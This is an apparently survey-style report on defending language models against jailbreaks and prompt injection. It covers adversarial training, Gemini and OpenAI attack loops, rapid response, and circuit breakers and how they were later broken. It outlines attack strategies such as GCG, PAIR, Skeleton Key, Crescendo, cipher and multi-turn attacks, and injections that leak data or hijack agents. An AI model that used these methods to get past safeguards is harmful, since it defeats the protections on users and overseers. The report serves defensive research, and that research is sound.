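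The standard remedy for decay is retraining. Saul and colleagues retrained the static classifier every month, adding 1% of the previous month's programs with correct labels, and its average F1 rose from 0.966 to 0.978. Retraining of this kind is attack-specific patching with a learned model in place of signatures, and experts have to keep supplying labels. An extended version of the Android study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

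### False alarms and the survival of signatures

Commercial antivirus products now raise few false alarms. Markus Selinger (2026) reported on a trial by the German institute AV-TEST, in which 14 products examined more than 1.5 million harmless applications. Thirteen products flagged at most two applications each, and the other raised 15 alarms and blocked two programs. Anthropic's newest classifiers flag 0.05% of traffic, and an antivirus product that flagged the same share of applications in this trial would have raised about 750 false alarms.

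The test is easier than real use because vendors have had plenty of time to approve the harmless files. AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* describes these files as coming from an archive of known software built up over 15 years. Approving known files is also how vendors keep false alarms low in practice. The same file sits on many computers, so a vendor can correct a mistake once for all its customers. People rarely send a chatbot exactly the same message, so its developer can't approve messages in advance in this way.

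In AV-Comparatives' test, false alarms ranged from 2 to 54 per product, with an average of 14. More false alarms did not mean better protection. Kaspersky raised 2 and blocked 99.97% of the malware, while Panda raised 54 and blocked 99.17%.

Signatures remain useful because they are fast. Saul and colleagues cite a report that Microsoft blocked 4.5 million new malicious files a day in 2025, and running one file in a sandbox can take five minutes or more. At five minutes each, that many files would require more than 15,000 sandboxes running continuously. Matching a signature takes a fraction of a second on the user's own computer, so the slower methods can be reserved for files that match no signature.

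Like Snort rules, antivirus signatures are easy to share. Eight of the 20 products in AV-Comparatives' test use a detection engine licensed from another vendor, so one company's analysis of a new virus can protect the customers of several others. Mistakes spread the same way. Bitdefender, Total Defense and VIPRE, which all use Bitdefender's engine, raised the same four false alarms. AV-Comparatives also complains that vendors increasingly flag a file just because other vendors do.

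### Defences that do not have to recognize an attack

Cohen (1984) concluded that the only practical way to prevent viruses altogether was to limit how programs and information are shared. Several modern defences similarly restrict what any program can do, whether or not it looks malicious.

An allow-list names the programs that may run on a computer, and the computer blocks everything else, including malware no one has seen before. This suits a cash machine, which runs the same few programs for years, but the list is harder to maintain on a software developer's laptop, where new programs appear every day. Attackers respond by misusing programs already on the list, such as certutil.

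Sandboxing can also protect a computer in everyday use by limiting what each program can reach. A phone app without permission to read the owner's contacts can't steal them, however well its author has disguised the code. The attacker has to find a flaw in the sandbox or persuade the owner to grant permission. The same method works against prompt injection. An email assistant with no way to send messages can't forward private ones to an attacker, even if it tries to follow hidden instructions to do so.

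Memory-safe programming languages remove a whole class of flaws. Programs written in C or C++ can write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data. An attacker who sends an oversized input can sometimes use this to overwrite neighbouring memory and take control. For decades developers mostly found and patched such flaws one at a time. Rust prevents most of them because its compiler rejects code that breaks the language's memory rules, and Rust programs check the limits of stored data as they run.

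Google began writing much of Android's new code in Rust while leaving a lot of older C and C++ in place. According to The Hacker News (2025), memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that such vulnerabilities made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with an industry norm of 70%. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

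An estimate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, and people have had less time to look for flaws in the newer code. But even with another 50 undiscovered flaws, the Rust code would have only about 10 per million lines. Google caught the one known flaw before release, and a separate protection in Android's memory system would have turned any attempt to exploit it into a crash. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can bypass some of the language's checks, for example to control hardware. Rust also doesn't stop people from installing malicious apps, so Android phones still need malware detection.

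## What does patching a language model against known attacks achieve?

No training method rules out jailbreaks, so language model developers have mostly fixed weaknesses as people found them. Between 2022 and 2026, they automated much of this work.

In 2022 the usual method was refusal training. Testers tried by hand to get harmful answers out of a model, and developers then trained it to refuse similar requests. Developers often used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) credit this approach with substantial improvements but add that manual testing cannot explore everything an attacker might try.

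In 2023 people shared hand-written jailbreaks like Developer Mode on a public website and voted for the ones that worked. Developers could train their models on these jailbreaks too, but Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

Researchers also automated the attacks that year. GCG adds a string of characters to a harmful request and keeps changing the string to make the model more likely to begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure". Mazeika and colleagues report that an early attempt to train a model on a fixed list of attack prompts had negative results. One likely reason is that the list stays the same while the model changes, so the model can learn to refuse those prompts without resisting new ones that the same method would find.

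### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers, replaces the fixed list with a search for attacks that work on the model in its current state. It tries to solve this problem:

> min over *θ* of the average over *x* of [ max over *a* in *A* of *L*(*θ*, *a*(*x*)) ]

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *x* is a harmful request, *a* is one way of disguising it, and *A* is the set of attacks that the search covers. The loss *L* is high when the model complies with the disguised request and low when it refuses. The inner maximization finds the attack that works best on the current model, and the outer minimization changes the weights so that this attack fails. Training alternates between these two steps. In practice, developers add a term for performance on ordinary tasks, because the model could otherwise minimize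 the loss by refusing everything.

A low training loss doesn't mean that no attack works well. Nobody can list every text that might fool a model, so *A* leaves some attacks out, and the search usually finds a good attack instead of the best one. The maximum over part of a set is never larger than the maximum over the whole set, so the training loss understates the true worst case. If *A* contains only strings of gibberish, for example, nothing in the formula rewards the model for resisting a fluent argument for breaking its rules, and any such resistance is a side effect.

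Training a model on more attacks doesn't help much if the attacks are all alike. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more prompt injections left AI agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may contain one attack repeated many times.

### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2, based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral, against attacks found with GCG. GCG needed about 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU to find one attack on a model of this size. Training used eight attacks at each of 500 steps, so finding every attack from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours. Instead, they kept a pool of 180 attacks and, at each step, ran five rounds of GCG on eight of them before updating the model. Every 50 steps they reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied. The run took 128 GPU-hours.

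Each update made the model less likely to write the harmful opening that GCG targeted and more likely to write a fixed refusal. Each update also included some training on ordinary conversations.

Zou and colleagues later compared R2D2 with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, the ordinary chat model. The attack success rates included these:

| Attack | Ordinary Mistral | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% |
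| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm | 93.4% | 21.1% |
| Writing the opening words of the model's reply | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| PAIR, in which a language model rewords the request | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| TAP-T, which reuses prompts that a similar method developed against another model | 85.8% | 68.7% |
| None (harmful request only) | 57.8% | 16.5% |

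R2D2 resisted hand-written jailbreaks and AutoDAN fairly well even though it wasn't trained on either, so it had learned to do more than recognize GCG's gibberish. But PAIR and TAP-T still succeeded against it more than half the time.

The gap between the columns is hard to interpret because the two models had different starting points. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 from the base version of Mistral, which had only learned to predict text, while the ordinary chat model had gone through Mistral's own fine-tuning. They considered Zephyr, another chat model built on the same base, a more natural comparison. R2D2 did better than Zephyr against every attack, but by a smaller margin against PAIR and TAP.

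How well R2D2's method protects against other attacks also depends on the starting model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied the method to Llama-2-7B-chat, which already had refusal training. GCG's success rate fell from 16.8% to 0.7% and PAIR's from 17.7% to 6.5%. Training against GCG still helped more against GCG than against PAIR, but PAIR succeeded far less often than it had on Mistral after R2D2 training.

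R2D2 was also a somewhat worse chatbot. It scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, while the ordinary Mistral model scored 6.5 according to Mazeika and colleagues and 7.6 according to Zou and colleagues.

### Training against perturbed activations

Searching for attacks in text is slow because an attacker can't change a word slightly. GCG has to try many replacements and see which ones help. Activations can change by any amount, so a program can calculate which small change would do the most damage.

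Sheshadri and colleagues used this in latent adversarial training. They treated the model as two parts, *f*, which turns a prompt *x* into activations, and *g*, which turns activations into a reply. The attack adds a vector *δ* to the activations, so *g* receives *f*(*x*) + *δ*. The inner search picks the *δ*, up to a maximum length, that makes a harmful reply most likely, and the outer step trains the model to refuse anyway. They attacked four layers at once and combined this with similar attacks on the model's input vectors. Training took about nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2's method took more than 6,500 times as much.

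On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the full method cut the success rate of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%, that of PAIR from 8.9% to 3.3%, and that of attacks that write the opening of the model's reply from 48.8% to 6.8%. Refusal training alone cut GCG's success rate to 3.9% but raised PAIR's to 14.3%. The full method also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

The training included none of these text attacks, so the search over activations covered a wider range of attacks than GCG's search over strings. But it covers only changes up to the length limit, and a cleverly written prompt may move the activations further or in a direction the search missed. Sheshadri and colleagues found prompts by hand that still jailbroke the model. The method also needs examples of harmful replies, as circuit breakers do.

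### Attack-and-train loops at the large developers

Developers soon began training their commercial models against prompt injections too. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's October 2024 model card for two Claude 3.5 models, in which the company wrote that it had built test sets of injections and trained on adversarial interactions.

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) is a much more detailed account. It studies attacks that make Gemini leak private data. In a typical test, the conversation contains a user's passport number, and the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The email contains instructions to send the number to the attacker. Three programs searched for injections that worked. TAP and Actor-Critic used a language model to write and refine them, and Beam Search added random tokens to the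 end of a plain request. Finding a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

To train Gemini 2.5, they used successful injections as models for thousands more. They then got a safe reply to each by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept only replies that did what the user had asked and ignored the injection. Gemini trained on these examples, with further reinforcement learning. The training included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool. When the three programs searched for new attacks on each version, the best ones had these success rates:

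| Search program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training almost eliminated attacks that rely on random tokens, but fluent ones often still worked. Shi and colleagues also ran an easier test, reusing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. They write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had relied on this test alone. Even the harder test used the same search programs as the training, and they say that protection against unknown kinds of attack is "unquantifiable".

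In the calendar test, a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information protected against attacks better than the training did. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. However, the warning could hinder a user who wants the assistant to enter a passport number on a flight booking, and Shi and colleagues suspect it suits this simple test too well. The training had no noticeable effect on Gemini's general abilities.

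In late 2025 Anthropic said it had rewarded Claude Opus 4.5 during training for resisting prompt injections in simulated web pages. The company's automated attacker, which combined known techniques, succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone and 1.4% when other safeguards were added. Anthropic wrote that human researchers were still consistently better than automated systems at finding creative attacks.

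In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described a "rapid response loop" for the company's browsing agent. An attacker model writes an injection, tests it in a simulator, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and tries again. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage in finding attacks first. One attack the attacker model found used a malicious email to make the agent send the user's CEO a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that currently work, and had just released a retrained version to all users. The company still thought prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

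OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people. A search over random strings would miss these attacks.

By July OpenAI had a much stronger search for attacks, described in *GPT-Red* (2026). It uses an attacker model trained by playing against a varied group of defender models. The attacker is rewarded when an injection works, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting it and finishing the user's task. Wallace (2026), in *GPT-Red*, calls this the largest documented training run for language model safety. In scenarios unlike those in its training, GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. It also took control of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cut the price of an expensive item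 to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Like R2D2's 7.8%, this figure measures resistance to the attacker used in training. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, whose success rate reached at least 95% on GPT-5.1. These attacks now work less than 10% of the time.

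Some of the best results come from combining training with other defences. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when one safeguard scanned incoming text and another blocked dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, the attack success rate was 3.7%. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

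A model can become more resistant to attacks without refusing more harmless requests. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult requests from real users and human testers more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused harmless requests less often.

### Rapid response

Peng and colleagues make the strongest case for patching, because they don't expect any defence to stop every attack. In 2024 they noted that many new defences, including circuit breakers, had failed publicly within hours of release. They aimed to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples of each.

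Each system they defended has a guard, a separate language model that screens requests before the main model sees them. When a new jailbreak appears, another language model summarizes its strategy and writes similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. For example, a jailbreak that hides a question about explosives in an unfinished Python script could produce others that hide questions about fraud. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation, and made 1,000 attempts for each strategy. They tested six strategies, each with a variant that the defences had not seen:

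| Strategy | How it works | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model keeps rewording the request | Also translates or misspells words and inserts random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or Python script to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to put a warning on harmful answers instead of refusing | Also tells it to begin by agreeing |
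| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a Caesar cipher or ASCII code | Uses Morse code |

They compared five ways to use the original and generated jailbreaks:

- fine-tuning the guard on them
- having a language model write text patterns that match them, much like signatures
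- training a simple classifier on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of prompts
- showing the guard the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new request
- adding text to every request that is meant to neutralize the attack

Fine-tuning the guard worked best. After one example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold on familiar variants and more than 15-fold on unseen ones, averaged over three main models. The text patterns also cut the rate more than 15-fold on familiar variants, but were much weaker on unseen ones. Much of the improvement came from proliferation. Across both tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the guard was fine-tuned only on the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it was fine-tuned with the full set of generated ones.

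All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. The fine-tuned guard had the smallest increase, partly because Peng and colleagues adjusted its threshold to keep refusals near their original level. They measured these refusals on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and also used WildChat requests as harmless examples in training. They acknowledge that the guard may have done well partly by learning what WildChat looks like. Filters had also removed inappropriate content from the collection, so it probably contained few borderline requests, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose.

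A 15-fold reduction is impressive for so little data, but every unseen variant belonged to one of the six strategies the defence had already been exposed to. The experiment doesn't measure how well the defence works against a new strategy that no one has noticed yet.

### Is a quick fix quick enough?

Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognize a harmful answer after sending it, perhaps through a review that is too slow to run during the conversation. They also hope that well-meaning users will find many jailbreaks first and report them, for instance through bounty programmes.

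Piet and colleagues built a self-retraining detector that kept up with jailbreaks from 2023 because those changed gradually. But it couldn't learn from an attack it had labelled harmless, so they built a second monitor to look for new jailbreaks. This monitor separates the exploit from the harmful question, attaches the exploit to several other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a language model answers them.

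When both systems flagged 1% of harmless requests, the second monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and the retrained detector missed 0.2%. But the second monitor was better at catching attacks unlike those in the training data, including GCG. Piet and colleagues suggest using this monitor to alert human analysts, because its false alarms could corrupt automatic retraining.

Their dataset probably makes attacks look easier to notice than they are. It contains general-purpose jailbreaks that people shared publicly, and popular ones from the voting site appear more often. Developers have many chances to spot a jailbreak that thousands of people use, but they may never notice and fix one that someone keeps private and uses only a few times. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the response system works might design attacks around it.

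The second assumption is that an attacker needs repeated access to do serious harm. Suppose a jailbreak produces 200 harmful answers a day. Fixing it after one day instead of seven prevents 1,200 of them, which is a large benefit if the answers are scam emails. If one answer can cause a disaster, the 200 produced on the first day may be too many, and Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate in such cases. Rapid response is more likely to work against someone who needs a model's help over weeks of laboratory work, or who tests a jailbreak on minor requests before trying a dangerous one.

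A prompt injection often needs to work only once to cause harm. OpenAI could retrain its browsing agent after finding an attack that made the agent send a resignation letter to the CEO, but if a real attacker had found the attack first, the letter would already have been sent.

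## How do circuit breakers work, and how well did they hold?

In 2024 Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breakers as a defence that wouldn't need a new patch for each new attack. They expected the activations behind a harmful answer to be much the same whatever prompt led to it. A language model's activations pass through a series of states as it writes its answer one token at a time. If training disrupts the states that produce a harmful answer, the model can't finish writing it.

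"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" contrasts circuit breaking with refusal training and adversarial training, which teach a model to enter a refusing state when it receives a harmful request. Under those methods the harmful states still exist, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can reach them. The paper also argues that the length of an answer helps the defender, because an attacker has to keep the model on course through every step and a defence can interrupt it at any of them.

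### The training procedure

The main version of the method, representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. For the circuit breaker set, which contains harmful material, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then removed any that closely resembled the test requests in the HarmBench benchmark. The retain set contains text that the model should process as before, including ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous (from a test called XSTest) and, for Llama-3, examples of proper refusals.

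When a model already refuses well, a harmful request puts it in a refusing state, and circuit-breaker training would then disrupt the refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore added harmful answers to the training data without the requests that led to them. On Llama-3, this cut the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

During training, a frozen copy of the original model and the model in training both read the same text, and the procedure compares their activations at two layers. For harmful text it uses the rerouting loss:

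> *L*<sub>reroute</sub> = max(0, cos(*h*, *h′*)), where cos(*h*, *h′*) = (*h* · *h′*) / (‖*h*‖ ‖*h′*‖)

Here *h* is the original model's activation and *h′* is the new model's. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Real activations in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 dimensions, but two are enough to show how the loss works. Suppose that a harmful text originally produces the activation (1, 0):

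| New activation | Cosine similarity | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0 |

Training starts with the activation in the first row and moves it towards the one in the third, where the loss reaches zero. The last row shows the effect of the cut-off, without which the loss would keep falling until the activation reached (−1, 0), the opposite of the original. The loss also ignores the activation's length, so (0, 5) and (0, 1) give the same loss. Zou and colleagues found that activations often became much longer once circuit-breaking began, although they had not trained for this.

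For text in the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

> *L*<sub>retain</sub> = ‖*h* − *h′*‖

If a harmless text's activation moved from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), this loss would be the square root of 0.4² + 0.8², or about 0.89. Any change in direction or length increases it.

The total loss is a weighted sum whose weights change during training. At step *t* of *T*, the rerouting loss has weight *α*(1 − *t*/2*T*) and the retain loss has weight *αt*/2*T*. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues used *α* = 10 and 150 steps, so the weights start at 10 and 0 and end at 5 and 5. Training first concentrates on disrupting harmful states, then gives more weight to preserving normal ones. Training took 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU, compared with 128 GPU-hours for R2D2. The finished model needs no more compute to run than the original.

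A model with circuit breakers may still refuse a harmful request. If an attack gets past the refusal, the model typically starts on the harmful answer and then drifts into meaningless text. In one test, Zou and colleagues wrote the opening words of a drug recipe as if the model had begun its reply. Llama-3's activations diverged from their usual pattern while it was processing those words. When the researchers disguised the drug's name, Mistral's activations changed only after it had started generating text.

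### The original tests

The tests covered plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which Zou and colleagues had used in training. They did choose the method's settings with the help of attack examples from another part of HarmBench, so the attacks were not entirely new to the defence. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers |
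|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (harmful request only) | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| TAP-T | 17.4% | 2.1% | 85.8% | 17.5% |
| Writing the opening words of the reply | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Changing the model's input vectors | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

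R2D2 did better against GCG, the attack used in its training, but its average attack success rate was 31.7%. Circuit breakers had little effect on the models' abilities. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, Llama-3's score went from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral's from 7.60 to 7.53. The average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by half a point for Llama-3 and stayed the same for Mistral.

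Circuit breakers also worked on models that accept images or take actions. Zou and colleagues attacked a model that accepts images by making small changes to the pictures, and circuit breakers reduced its compliance with harmful requests from 91.0% to 14.3%. A prompt telling the model to avoid harmful answers worked well without an attack, but the model complied 96.2% of the time under attack. In another test, Llama-3 could take actions such as sending emails, and the testers forced its reply to begin with the name of the action. Circuit breakers reduced the share of harmful requests it carried out from 82% to 14%.

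To test whether the models had become less helpful, Zou and colleagues gave them 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The share that got a refusal or a meaningless answer rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. They point out that R2D2 refused 10.6% of the same requests and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%. Still, an extra 4 percentage points is a lot for a widely used chatbot. Anthropic thought that refusing 0.38% of traffic had limited the use of its early classifiers, although real traffic and WildChat may contain different proportions of borderline requests.

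### Probes and categories of harm

Zou and colleagues also tried reading activations without changing them. They trained probes to distinguish the activations of the two training sets, and replaced the model's answer with a refusal as soon as any token in it scored as harmful. They set the probes' thresholds so that every system refused about as many WildChat requests as the model with circuit breakers. The attack success rates here are averages over five tests:

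| Defence | Llama-3: harmless requests refused | Llama-3: attack success | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Mistral: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 2.2% | 32.6% | 2.0% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 6.2% | 9.0% | 3.6% | 19.0% |
| Small neural network probe | 6.2% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 6.2% | 3.1% | 3.4% | 11.2% |

Circuit breakers had the best averages, but the neural network probe came close and did better in two of the five tests on Mistral. However, the comparison favoured the probes, because none of the attacks took them into account. Circuit breakers are part of the model, so when GCG searched the model for weaknesses, it was also searching the circuit breakers.

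Zou and colleagues also tested whether circuit breakers protect against kinds of harm missing from their training data. They divided the data into six categories, trained a separate version of Llama-3 on each, and tested every version on all six. Protection was strong within the training category, but in other categories it depended largely on how closely they resembled the training category, so leaving a kind of harm out of the training data is risky. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities gave wider protection than training on cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to these differences.

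The retain set also affects how strict the model is. Removing the examples of proper refusals from it lowered average attack success on Llama-3 from 2.5% to 0.6%, but also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.0 to 7.7.

### What happened after the release

Peng and colleagues noted that people publicly broke the method within hours of its release. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reached a 100% attack success rate against both released models with full access to them, compared with 9.6% and 15.7% in the original tests.

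Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their main models on their own servers and let users send them only messages or files, so attackers don't have full access to these models. Schwinn and Geisler call the threat they tested unrealistically strong for such closed models. Their attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers, so it doesn't reveal a flaw specific to circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had also called the threat unrealistic, but they had included tests of this kind to represent the worst case. After the new result, those tests no longer support a claim of worst-case robustness.

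Success rates also depend on what counts as success. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) ran their own full-access attacks on Llama-3 with circuit breakers. HarmBench's classifier, which the earlier evaluations used, scored 90% of the attacks as successful, while a stricter classifier scored 29%. Simko and colleagues think HarmBench's classifier often judges an answer by its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. By the stricter measure, circuit breakers still reduced attack success, from 90% without them to 29%. But lenient scoring probably doesn't explain the 100% result, because Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 answers per model by hand and found only one mistake.

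Anyone can download an open-weight model, which gives them full access to it and lets them retrain it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that further training can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps. They trained models from scratch on data without text about dangerous biology, and these models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining. The models could still use dangerous information in their prompts, and circuit breakers helped against that. No combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and put dangerous information in its prompt.

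The reply about closed models also doesn't cover attacks that need only ordinary access. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that 54.2% of automated multi-message attacks succeeded against Llama-3 with circuit breakers. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model scored the attacks, and its scores did not always match the researchers' own judgements of what counted as a success. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message. But people often have longer conversations with chatbots, and a defence that works only on the first message leaves those unprotected.

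### Is there one harmful state?

The multi-turn result also bears on the method's premise that harmful output passes through recognizable states whatever the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from the model with circuit breakers, using the same harmful and harmless examples as Zou and colleagues. The classifier was 99.9% accurate on new single-turn examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues then tested it on activations from five successful multi-turn jailbreaks. By the end of each conversation, the activations for the harmful answer looked more harmless than harmful.

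When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the same answer after a direct harmful request, its activations moved towards the harmful group. The model's internal state during an answer therefore depends partly on the preceding conversation, and the circuit breakers had learned to disrupt only some of the states that can produce harmful text. The evidence is limited to five conversations with one family of models, but it offers a plausible explanation of why the defence failed.

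In a wider study, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) reached a somewhat different conclusion. They tested three models against three automated multi-turn attack methods, and examined activations at the end of the user's message instead of during the answer. For each attack method, they calculated the average difference between activations in harmful conversations and in harmless ones on matching topics, then measured how well this direction in activation space separated the two groups. Separation improved as the conversations went on, so the models were still representing the harmfulness of what the user wanted.

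However, the directions for only two of the three attack methods were fairly well aligned, and the third was close to a right angle from both. A direction calculated from one method usually worked less well on the others. This suggests that harmfulness remains readable during a long conversation but not always along the same direction, which makes it harder to cover with one set of training examples. Husieva and Alvarez did not test any defence, so their results don't show whether training on more directions would solve the problem.

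### Versions trained on longer conversations

One repair is to add multi-turn attacks to the circuit breaker set, as Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did in *X-Boundary*. They tested the retrained model against three multi-turn attacks and found that it refused far more harmless requests, including questions such as what harm methamphetamine does to the body. The activations for these borderline questions lay close to those for harmful ones, and training had disrupted both.

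They therefore added a third loss that pushes the two groups apart. It uses the same cosine similarity with a cut-off at zero, this time between the activations for a refusal and those for a good answer to a borderline question. On Llama-3-8B the results included these:

| | Original model | Retrained circuit breakers | With the separation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: ActorAttack | 58.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
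| Attack success: Crescendo | 34.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Attack success: RedQueen | 25.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Harmless requests refused: OR-Bench | 8.0% | 36.0% | 8.0% |
| Harmless requests refused: PHTest | 13.7% | 52.0% | 28.7% |

The separation loss removed the extra refusals on one test and about 60% of them on the other, and it barely reduced protection. But this version is partly a patch, because Lu and colleagues retrained circuit breakers on multi-turn attacks after such attacks had broken them. The training conversations came from the same earlier work as ActorAttack, although the improvement against Crescendo and RedQueen suggests that the model learned something more general.

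### The cost to harmless requests

Later tests found a larger effect on harmless requests than the WildChat results had suggested. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, retested the models that Zou and colleagues had released. Averaged over eight sets of attacks, the attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Llama-3 and 11.7% against Mistral, so the models were still well protected against many attacks. But Llama-3's compliance with harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks fell from 92.0% to 52.4%.

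The same model did as well as the original on XSTest, the set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but this is weak evidence because Zou and colleagues had put XSTest in the retain set. Yousefpour and colleagues also trained circuit breakers on their own data, and this version answered 89.2% of the harmless jailbreak-style requests while resisting attacks almost as well. Here too, some of the training data came from the same collection as the test, but the comparison still suggests that the choice of training examples matters a great deal.

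In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested circuit breakers on attacks developed against other models, a way to attack a closed model without access to it. Only 1% of these attacks worked on Mistral and none worked on Llama-3. But when they gave the same models harmless requests from OR-Bench, 22% of Mistral's answers and 77% of Llama-3's were gibberish. Llama-3's refusal rate on this test had fallen by 48.6 percentage points, so a developer who counted only refusals would have thought it had become more helpful.

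Zou and colleagues had counted meaningless answers in their WildChat test and found few problems. The results probably differ because OR-Bench consists of requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse, while most WildChat requests are far from any dangerous subject.

### Changing the loss

The original loss functions help explain why borderline requests suffer. In the two-dimensional example, training moves a harmful activation from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If a harmless text produced (0, 1) before training and still does, both losses are zero even though the model now represents the two texts identically. Simko and colleagues point out that the method has no term that keeps harmful activations away from harmless ones, or that groups harmful activations together so that the model treats them consistently.

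Several newer versions add such terms. RepBend, by Yousefpour and colleagues, pushes harmful activations further from their original positions while making them similar to each other. It reduced average attack success to 3.1% on Llama-3 and 3.2% on Mistral, and Yousefpour and colleagues report only a small loss of general ability. But when Simko and colleagues tested the released Llama-3 version, its score on a set of school mathematics problems had dropped from 75% to 49%, whereas the original circuit breakers left that score unchanged.

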